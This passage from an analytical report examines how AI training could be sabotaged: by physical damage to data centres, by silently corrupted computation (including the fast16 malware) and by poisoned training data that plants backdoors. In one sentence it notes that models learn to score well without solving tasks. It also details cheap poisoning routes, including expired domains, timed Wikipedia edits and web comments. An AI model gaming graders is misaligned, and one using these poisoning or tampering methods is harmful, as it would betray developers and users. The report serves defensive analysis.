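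Most of the systems went offline because the government shut them down to protect them. The fire directly damaged 96 computer systems, while the government shut down 647, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*. Cooling worked again by the morning of 28 September, but eleven days after the fire only a quarter of the 647 were back. The authorities later raised the number of affected systems to 709, and the last returned on 30 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Officials also lost 858 terabytes of working files because the storage system that held them had no usable backup elsewhere.

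Carelessness caused the fire. South Korea's state auditors found that a contractor had subcontracted the battery work to two unlicensed firms, which did not cut the power to the battery rack before starting. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that five months earlier the data centre had refused a fire inspection because its server rooms were a security zone. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, nearly six times the centre's own estimate.

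The contractors' easy access might encourage a saboteur to imitate such an accident. But a fire brings in police, insurers and auditors, who start investigating at once and have physical remains to examine. A training cluster might also recover faster than Daejeon did, because its operator would have to restart one job from a checkpoint rather than hundreds of unrelated government services. This assumes that a copy of the checkpoint survived and other chips were available.

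The second case was an act of war. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage within days. It described structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Amazon at first expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

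That was too hopeful. More than six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three zones in the Emirates, and that some customers' data was permanently lost. Cloud companies separate their zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that one accident won't disable them all. That separation wasn't enough in Bahrain, where one zone was damaged in March and a second was disrupted in April. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved their work elsewhere between the two incidents, on Amazon's advice. Amazon plans to report on Bahrain again in early 2027.

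Daejeon was an accident and the Gulf strikes were open warfare, so neither was covert sabotage, and both affected ordinary computing services rather than training clusters. The two events still show that a data centre can stay down for months after physical damage, and that customers who can move their work elsewhere lose far less than the building's owner.

### Gladstone's six-month claim

Harris and Harris make the best-known claim that such an outage would be cheap to cause. They say an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. That would match the delay Delaney requires for sabotage to count, and a small criminal gang could afford the attack.

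Their claim essentially combines two spoken estimates from a November 2024 visit to a data centre that houses AI clusters. The brothers went with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator judged that a strike on a key component could cost less than $20,000. When the brothers asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least."

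The published version leaves out the location, the component and the method. It also blacks out part of the security chief's answer, so a reader can't tell what he thought would take six months. It contains no test, no engineering calculation and no record of a similar repair. The brothers say their sources asked them to withhold the details, which is reasonable if the weakness is as bad as they believe, but outsiders can't check the claim. Gladstone also advises the American government on AI security and recommends expensive new protection for data centres, so it has an interest in the threat being taken seriously.

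A six-month outage is still plausible. The normal wait for a large transformer is longer than that, and Amazon's sites in the Gulf have been down for longer. The low price is also plausible if the target is a single exposed component with no spare. But the operators describe a physical strike on equipment, which would be obvious the same day even if the attacker stayed anonymous, unlike malware that works unseen for months.

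The brothers themselves say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and that special government powers could weaken the threat further by considerably shortening the wait for key components. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports their view that even sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, are probably vulnerable, and that dozens could prove impossible to refit. These views are compatible, because protecting a site against one cheap strike is a much smaller job than securing it against every method a state might use.

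Even if the claim is right, it applies to only one site. A developer with several sites could move its most important training run to another one and postpone less urgent work. To delay the whole project by six months, the attacker would have to hit most of the possible backup sites at nearly the same time, before guards at the remaining sites learned what to look for.

### A queue is not a ration

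Sanctions kept Iran from buying more centrifuge parts, but an American AI developer that loses a transformer faces only a wait for a new one, which it can pay to shorten. Yury Dvorkin, who led a Johns Hopkins University study of the transformer shortage, told Newsweek that utilities have to outbid data centre developers who can pay extra for faster delivery (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Some firms buy production slots before choosing where to build, and others refurbish old units or generate power on site.

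The published waits are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast of how long a damaged site would stay offline. Some equipment brokers tell POWER that there is no real shortage and that buyers look in too few places. Brokers have an interest in saying so because they sell the equipment, but even if they are only half right, a developer in an emergency could wait much less than 128 weeks.

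A conflict with China could make the wait for transformers much longer. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports their finding that a trade disruption would push the transformer shortfall to 25 percent. Harris and Harris expect China to quietly delay shipments of transformers and generators during an AI race. A government that had just sabotaged a site could delay repairs the same way, without another attack.

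Chips are harder to find second-hand in the quantities a cluster needs. Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the largest buyers reserve them long in advance. An American developer that lost tens of thousands could take chips from its other work, rent them from a cloud company or ask the manufacturer for an earlier delivery, and its government could help by redirecting orders. A Chinese developer has fewer of these options because American export controls restrict what it may buy. Unless China's own factories could fill the gap, each destroyed chip would reduce a limited supply, much as each destroyed centrifuge does for Iran.

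## Can the calculations in a training run be corrupted unnoticed?

Small errors can enter a training run unnoticed. In the largest clusters this happens by accident every week or two, because chips sometimes return a wrong result without reporting an error. It is harder to do enough damage to matter without being noticed. If a saboteur wasted half of the computation, the final loss would rise by only about 0.03. A developer who relied on forecasts could miss that increase, but would probably discover the sabotage by repeating part of the work on clean machines. This check fails if every machine runs the same altered software, which is how a piece of malware from about 2005 avoided detection.

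### The malware that changed the answers

The malware fast16, which the security company SentinelOne disclosed in April 2026, falsified the results of calculations without damaging the computers that ran them. It is a closer precedent for sabotaging an AI model than Stuxnet, which broke machines and hid the damage with false readings.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a driver, a program deep inside the operating system, that could alter applications as a Windows computer loaded them from disk into memory. Its oldest components date from 2005, about two years before the first known copy of Stuxnet. When someone started an application, the driver searched the application's code for about a hundred patterns. If it found the right ones, it inserted its own instructions, including a block that rescaled numbers the application was working on. The file on the disk stayed unchanged. SentinelOne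 searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more patterns. These were tools for precise calculation in engineering and physics.

Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed two of the targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre, so a car crash simulation on an infected computer would have given correct results. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and passes 30 only under the shock of an implosion, so Symantec concludes that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research.

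The falsification was also gradual. In LS-DYNA, the malware began to reduce the calculated pressure at a density of 30 and would have cut it to one percent of its true value at 60. If the reduction was linear, an engineer whose simulation reached 33 would have seen a pressure about ten percent too low, which is still a plausible value.

An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. The designers of fast16 seem to have anticipated this, because the malware copied itself to other machines on the local network through shared folders and weak passwords. A second computer in the same building would probably give the same wrong answer. The malware stayed inside the target's network and did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products.

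Researchers can only infer who made fast16. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published files from the US National Security Agency, including a list of drivers that the agency's hackers might find on computers they had broken into. The entry for fast16 contained the words "nothing to see here". SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the malware may be American, mainly because of this entry. But the list also covered other countries' tools, so the entry proves only that the agency knew about fast16. The target is also uncertain. OODA Loop calls Iran the likely target, and the independent analyst Reversemode (2026) thinks it plausible that Iran relied on this kind of simulation software at the time.

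Nobody knows what the malware achieved. Symantec points out that it changed only a few output values, so an expert might have noticed that they no longer fitted the rest. The malware contained rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers apparently added a set for an older version after covering a newer one. Perhaps the users saw strange results, blamed the update rather than sabotage, and went back to the earlier version, so the attackers added rules for it. This is guesswork, because it assumes that the rules appear in the order the attackers wrote them.

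An AI developer would have two advantages over those engineers. The developer can test a model directly, while the engineers could hardly detonate a bomb to check a simulation. Training also corrects some of its own mistakes. A simulation passes a wrong number on to its user, but a training run carries it into later steps, each of which compares the model's predictions with real text again.

### An intern at ByteDance

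The AI industry has its own case of alleged sabotage, on a much smaller scale. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance claims that an intern surnamed Tian tampered with code in a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. In October, after rumours of serious damage spread on Chinese social media, the company said he had been "maliciously interfering" with a training task (Chen, *South China Morning Post*).

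ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that suing an intern is unusual in China, especially for so much.

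These are one side's allegations, and a court can accept a lawsuit without upholding it. ByteDance says that Tian disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company also rejected rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs. A company has good reason to play down such an embarrassment. ByteDance has also not said publicly how it discovered the tampering or how much work the team had to repeat.

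If the dates are right, though, someone with ordinary access interfered with a training project for up to two months, while his colleagues either noticed nothing or blamed the problems on something else. The case is weak evidence about how long an insider could damage a company's flagship model unnoticed, because a small research project probably gets less scrutiny.

### What a wrong sum does to a model

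Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Manufacturing defects and aging can cause it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, traced the histories of defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 percent appeared after about a year of use.

Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini*. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar rate at ByteDance in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 chips. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have more than one a day.

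The most direct evidence of what these errors do comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 faulty servers that a cloud company had kept out of service, paired each with a healthy one, and trained the same model on both. Their software ran every operation in a fixed order, so healthy servers produced identical results and any difference had to come from the fault.

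Within a single calculation, fewer than one value in 5,000 was wrong on all but two of the servers, but some values were off by more than a hundred times their correct size. The errors in the gradient were much smaller, at most 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. Over a longer period of pre-training, the loss on the faulty servers was almost the same as on the healthy ones, but the faulty servers' weights drifted further and further from those of the healthy servers.

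The drift may be harmless, because training that takes a different path can still produce an equally good model. One server made no errors for the first 450 steps, but after it made one, its weights also began to drift quickly. The servers that made many errors did not drift much faster than those that made few. Ma and colleagues infer that an error can push training onto a different path, and that the paths then separate largely by themselves.

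They checked this by fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights, which means training it further on a narrow task. On one set of questions, the model from the healthy server scored 90.8 percent, and a second healthy run that saw the examples in a different order scored 89.5. Nearly all the models from faulty servers fell between those two scores, but one scored zero. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, and it had no time to recover. The loss on two other servers had jumped earlier, and their final models were fine.

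The size and the direction of an error both matter. Suppose that an error of size ε enters the weights at every step. If each error points in a random direction, they partly cancel, and after *T* steps they add up to about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$$

If they all point the same way, they add up to

$$\varepsilon T$$

After 100,000 steps, random errors of size ε per step add up to about 316ε and steady ones to 100,000ε, so a steady error moves the weights as far in 316 steps as a random one does in 100,000. Random errors shrink further when the cluster averages gradients, because a fault in one of twelve copies of the model contributes only a twelfth of its size.

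The two formulas leave out training's tendency to correct itself, and even a steady error can be harmless. If a fault made every gradient one percent too small, most models would train almost exactly as before, since the usual training methods divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. To do lasting damage unnoticed, an error has to be small and steady and push the weights in a direction that later steps don't correct. The published experiments used real defects or randomly placed faults, so they provide little evidence of how much harm a carefully designed error could do.

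*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) shows that the frequency of faults matters, using artificial faults introduced while training a small model for 1,000 steps. The final loss was 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with faults at one in ten steps, and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as with no faults.

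A longer test ran for 10,000 steps, with a fault introduced about once every hundred steps and lasting up to five. The smallest model finished with a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50. The clean runs had reached the damaged runs' final losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps. These were stress tests on a single chip, with far more faults than a real cluster has. At one fault a week, a setback of 40 steps would be negligible in a run that completes a thousand steps a day. A saboteur who stays within the normal rate of accidental faults therefore probably does very little damage, unless each fault is much worse than an accidental one.

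Large errors often make the loss jump, so engineers notice them. But *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the jump is a poor guide to the harm. The team placed faults in different parts of two small models and measured the peak disturbance and how much remained at the end. The largest disturbances to the loss tended to fade, while some faults that barely moved it at first did the most lasting damage, and an engineer who looks only for spikes would miss them.

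### How developers find a bad chip

A chip with a silent fault looks healthy and often works correctly, so engineers usually find it by repeating a calculation and checking whether the answer changes. For the first Gemini models, Google reran suspicious calculations and searched for faulty chips on idle and spare machines. On earlier large runs, finding the machine responsible could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

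*Gemini 2.5* describes a faster version. The software immediately repeats any step whose measurements look suspicious and compares checksums, short numerical summaries of each chip's intermediate results, to find where they diverge. It usually identifies a failing chip within a few minutes. Google repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps, and six percent of those repeats involved real corruption, or about one step in 6,700 over the whole run.

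This method helps only if something looks suspicious first. The faulty servers that Ma and colleagues studied often produced a normal loss, and Lei and colleagues report that most of the incidents they found had set off no alarm in the training software. Their system, AEGIS, checks calculations continuously, flagging doubtful ones as they happen and repeating them later, when a chip would otherwise be idle. On jobs of about 10,000 GPUs, it slowed training by only 0.86 percent.

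AEGIS relies partly on checksums for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a training run. A year earlier, Ma and colleagues had tried such checksums and found them unreliable, because AI chips round numbers heavily and ordinary rounding can look like an error. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by using the more precise running totals that the chips keep internally. In their deployment, other tests later found only one incident that AEGIS had missed.

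Testing chips in advance is less dependable. Lei and colleagues say that NVIDIA's diagnostic tools catch about 70 percent of defective GPUs, whereas Zheng and colleagues say that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent. Both teams include ByteDance engineers, so they may be describing different tests. A chip can also pass these tests and still fail on the particular numbers that come up in training.

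Before these tools existed, finding a bad chip could be slow. Zheng and colleagues describe a run whose loss suddenly jumped. Engineers restarted it ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in at least six of those attempts, but not always at the same step. A programming error would usually cause the jump at the same step, so they concluded that the hardware was faulty. In other cases, they suspected the software first and spent days or weeks looking for a bug that didn't exist.

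Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument that sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck depends on this kind of confusion. But engineers who suspect the software first will check the code, where an intruder or an insider is most likely to have made a change. Although this habit delays the discovery of faulty chips, it probably speeds up the discovery of altered code.

ByteDance has also removed much of the randomness that would conceal an attack. It fixes the order in which chips add numbers, and controls the other sources of variation, so that two healthy copies of the model produce identical results from identical data. Zheng and colleagues found that this changed step time by no more than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent. When something seems wrong, their system gives two halves of the cluster the same data and looks for where their results differ. It has handled 40 incidents,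 and training resumes within an hour of isolating the faulty part. Developers can therefore largely eliminate non-determinism, at least in pre-training, and *Superintelligence Strategy* is wrong to treat it as a lasting advantage for the saboteur.

### Could someone secretly make a model mediocre?

A saboteur who wants a disappointing model, not a failed run, has to keep the final loss close to what the developer expects. Developers form that expectation by training much smaller models and extrapolating. The best-known formula for doing so comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

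$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *L* is the final loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, since nobody can predict the next word perfectly. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

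$$L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94$$

Now suppose that sabotage makes half of the computation useless. The model is still the same size, but it has learned only as much as it would have from half the text. Only the last term changes, and the loss rises by

$$0.163\,(2^{0.28} - 1) \approx 0.035$$

A developer who knew in advance that it had half the computation would also choose a smaller model, and its loss would rise by only 0.027. Both figures are close to 0.03, which means that the sabotaged model would, on average, give the correct next word a probability about three percent lower than the clean one.

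The original fit was slightly off. In 2024, analysts at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed the data from DeepMind's published charts and obtained different constants, which make the effect even smaller. The table shows how much the loss rises for a model of Chinchilla's size if sabotage wastes a given share of the training.

| Share of training wasted | Rise in loss, original fit | Rise in loss, Epoch AI's fit |
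|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 75% | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.148 | 0.099 |

Clean runs differ by even less than these small amounts. When Altenbernd and colleagues trained the same small model from different random starting points, the final losses varied by 0.001 to 0.002. Xia and colleagues repeated clean runs on two small models and found differences of at most 0.0005. If large models vary as little, wasting half of the training would raise the loss by at least ten times the normal variation, and anyone with a clean run to compare would see it.

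Developers train a frontier model only once, so they have to judge the run against a forecast, which is less accurate than a second run would be. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but it did not publish a margin of error. A one percent error in a loss of 1.94 is 0.019, which is nearly the increase that Epoch AI's fit gives for wasting half of the training. A two percent error would be at least as large as the increase under either that fit or the original one. A developer with forecasts of that accuracy might lose half of its computation without seeing anything clearly unusual.

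Sabotage could therefore make a model mediocre without an obvious departure from the forecast loss, but only within a narrow range. Wasting ten percent of the training would be almost impossible to see in the loss, but would also make little difference to a race between states. Wasting 75 percent would raise the loss by two and a half to four times a one-percent forecasting error, which ought to make the developer suspicious. The attacker would have to waste an amount between these two, on a model that has never existed, without the developer's data or small trial runs. Altenbernd and colleagues' results suggest how hard that would be, because changing only the frequency of a fault took the effect from nothing to total failure.

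The developer also doesn't have to wait for the final loss. It can return to a checkpoint, repeat a few thousand steps on machines it trusts, and compare the results with the original run. If training is deterministic, the two should match exactly. Even if it isn't, the developer can compare the original with a clean run rather than an uncertain forecast, and judge any gap against the small differences that Xia and colleagues measured.

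### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

The Chinchilla formula covers pre-training but not reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its highest-scoring attempts at problems. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google increased the computation it uses for this phase and that some of the scores come from other models.

In pre-training the text is fixed, so a slightly worse model still sees the same words at the next step. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training material. If it gets worse at a type of problem, it produces fewer good attempts and has less to learn from. An early disturbance can grow this way, and two runs that nobody has tampered with can also end up further apart than they would in pre-training. Developers' formulas for this phase are less well established than the one for pre-training, and a recipe that worked on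 a small model may fail on a larger one.

Progress is also harder to measure. A developer can calculate the pre-training loss over billions of words, which leaves almost no sampling error. A typical test of problem-solving has far fewer questions. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers half of 1,000 test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 1.6 percentage points. Two equally good models could easily differ by three points on such a test. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

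A rising score can also mislead. If an intruder altered the program that grades the answers, the model would learn to score well on the altered grader, and the developer's chart would show steady improvement. Even without tampering, models often find ways to score well without solving the task. Sabotage would resemble this familiar problem, so the saboteur would probably escape detection for longer than one who caused occasional wrong sums in pre-training. The developer could still catch the tampering by testing the model on fresh problems with a separate grader.

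Replay works less well here too, because the order in which the model's answers reach the chips that update the weights can depend on small differences in timing. To repeat a step exactly, a developer has to record the model's answers and which version of the weights produced them. This is possible, but ByteDance's and Google's published replay results come mainly from pre-training, which is more orderly.

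### Which defences would stop a saboteur?

Developers built their replay tools to find defective chips, which produce different results from other chips. Altered software that runs on every chip produces the same wrong answer everywhere, as fast16 was meant to do across an engineering department, so comparing two infected machines would not reveal the sabotage.

Replay can still be powerful if the machine that repeats the work is clean. Ma and colleagues propose adding a spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different copy at each step and compares the gradients. Suppose that a developer repeats a randomly chosen share *r* of the work in this way, and that a saboteur corrupts a share *s* of it. The chance that the corruption escapes for *n* steps is about

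$$(1 - rs)^n \approx e^{-rsn}$$

If the developer repeats a random one-thousandth of the work and the saboteur slightly corrupts everything, the average wait before discovery is 1,000 steps, or less than a day in a 90-day run of 100,000 steps. A saboteur who corrupts only one percent of the work has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection for the whole run, but must do the damage in far fewer places. Random repetition therefore most easily finds small, steady errors, which are the hardest to see in the loss.

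This check assumes that the repeated calculation should match exactly. If the developer guards against altered software by using a different make of chip or an independently written program, the last digits will differ even without sabotage. The developer then has to accept small discrepancies, which could let a small enough error through. It might be sensible to use identical hardware with a separately built copy of the same software, though that copy would still contain anything the saboteur had put into the shared source code.

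Code review that requires a second engineer to approve every change makes it harder for an insider to alter a training project alone, as ByteDance accuses its intern of doing. But reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes, and a harmful change can resemble one. Review also covers only the code that people read. Few developers inspect every open-source package a run depends on, and they usually can't read the firmware that comes with their chips.

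Digital signatures protect software on its way from code review to the cluster. They let a machine verify that an approved person released a program and that nobody has changed it since. The Fast16 malware changed the simulation program's code only as it was loaded into memory, so a check of the program on disk would have found nothing wrong. A check of the driver that made the change could have exposed it. Symantec therefore advises organisations to keep an inventory of the drivers on their machines, flag any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and block programs they haven't approved. These measures don't stop an insider who is allowed to sign software, or an attacker who has compromised a supplier before it signs.

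The last safeguard is to test the model itself. If a separate team does this on its own machines, with its own questions and graders, a saboteur in the training cluster can't falsify the scores. Developers can also test checkpoints during the run, and so learn of a shortfall weeks earlier. Poor scores don't identify the cause, which could be bad data, poor settings or an attack, but they give the developer a reason to repeat part of the run on clean machines, where wrong arithmetic would show up. If the arithmetic is sound, the fault may lie in the data.

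## Can poisoned training data ruin a model?

Poisoned training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model, but it is a poor way to make a leading model worse overall. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that 250 poisoned documents can make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Lowering a frontier model's general ability would probably take many millions of documents. A saboteur might also try to make the owner distrust a sound model, and current methods for finding backdoors can reduce that distrust but not eliminate it.

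### Lost ability, backdoors and distrust

A saboteur who plants material in training data could have any of three aims.

| Aim | Effect on the model | What ordinary tests reveal | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Worse at most tasks | Lower scores | The share of the data that is bad |
| Backdoor | Normal until a chosen trigger appears | Usually nothing | Whether the model learns the trigger and keeps it through later training |
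| Distrust | Possibly none | Nothing that settles the matter | What the owner believes and can check |

To leave a rival with a mediocre model, as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, sabotage has to lower the model's general ability. Nearly all the alarming experiments concern backdoors, and a good backdoor leaves general ability intact. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one in models with four billion weights. The poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. This is evidence that poisoning doesn't reduce general ability, at least at the doses that backdoors need.

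### How much poison makes a model worse?

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, are among the few who have measured general decline. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a controlled share of the training text was corrupt, and compared them on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of *L*. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

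$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are fitted constants.

The simplest theory gives *a* = 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so changing its weights by a small amount ε raises the loss by only about ε². A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the harm. Halder and colleagues measured an exponent that was not a whole number. They hypothesize that the loss is almost flat in many directions around the minimum, and that a training run of limited length never settles in those directions. Both constants also changed with model size and training length, so a saboteur could not directly infer the harm to a large model from a trial on a small one.

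The harm depends on the poisoned share, whatever the exponent, and frontier datasets are enormous. One percent of a 15-trillion-token dataset is 150 billion tokens, or about 90 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Even that much poison might do little harm. If poison merely replaced useful text, the Chinchilla formula implies that spoiling a tenth of such a dataset would raise the loss by only about 0.0025. Cleverly designed text could do more harm per document, but planting tens of millions of documents unnoticed would be a huge operation.

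### The 250-document experiment

The Souly team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

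Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write nonsense after the trigger. The team chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training, whereas many dangerous behaviours show up only after further training.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the perplexity of the models' output after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's normal dataset and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which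 offsets the dilution.

This contradicted a common assumption that an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the data. It did not show that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

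They did find some evidence about later training in two other experiments. In the first, they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the second, they poisoned the fine-tuning of a model with eight billion weights so that it would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

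### Does the backdoor last?

Hu and colleagues directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training, using a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then put each model through a clean version of the later training stages that turn it into an agent, an AI system that acts on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

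It survived. In the largest model it worked on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string that the attacker has to insert. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. A success rate of only about eight percent per attempt would be enough to produce the higher one:

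$$1-(1-0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

A state that wants a rival's military system to fail at a particular moment needs a much more reliable attack than a criminal who targets thousands of users and needs to succeed only occasionally.

The attack also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. By the team's count, 0.0005 percent of the data was 2,500 documents, so 0.1 percent was about half a million. When they used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the agent misbehaved on 1.4 percent of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each, and they ran that test only once. It therefore seems that 250 documents are enough to teach a model a simple behaviour, but a useful one takes more.

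Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the Hu experiment, success with the naturally occurring trigger rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of poison, which praised one company over a competitor, and found that a larger model kept less of its effect after clean fine-tuning. At a dose of 0.1 percent, the poison initially shifted the preferences of models of every size by about 19 percentage points. After the fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the shift remained in a model with 65 million weights and 2.6 in one with 1.3 billion.

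Unlike the backdoor, the company preference had no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning can change a general preference, but it gives a model little chance to unlearn its response to a phrase that never appears in the training data. That might explain why the backdoor lasted and the preference faded, but not why model size had opposite effects in the two studies. Both teams used models far smaller than frontier models, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen at that scale.

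Too much poisoned data can also work against the saboteur. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that use software tools, confirms that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor takes hold. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models misbehaved even without the trigger, which would expose the attack.

### Poisoning a dataset from outside

Developers train models on text from billions of web pages, many of which strangers can edit, so a saboteur may not need to enter anyone's network. Researchers had long assumed that such poisoning was possible in principle, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could do it to ten real datasets.

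Researchers identified two weaknesses. The maintainers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. In the meantime some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one decides what the developer receives. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two popular datasets, which had about 400 million and 700 million images. The other weakness was in copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia made its copies on a predictable schedule, so a well-timed edit could stay in the copy after editors removed it from the site.

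Both weaknesses have partial remedies. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every item so that developers can detect later changes, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. However, harmless changes such as resizing an image also alter the fingerprint, and the method doesn't help if an item was already bad when the maintainer listed it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying pages in random order or giving moderators time to correct them first. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind at the time.

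Graf and colleagues examined public comment sections, which are open to almost anyone, and followed simulated poison through the steps that turn web pages into training data. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4 percent had comments. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Filters for language, quality and obvious junk then let through 5.5 percent of those. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

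$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about one in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate comes from one openly published set of filters and no live websites, and a leading developer's private filters might perform quite differently.

The filters had hardly any ability to recognise poison. They rejected about 95 percent of poisoned pages, but they also rejected about 93 percent of the same kind of pages with their original comments, because they were discarding low-quality pages.

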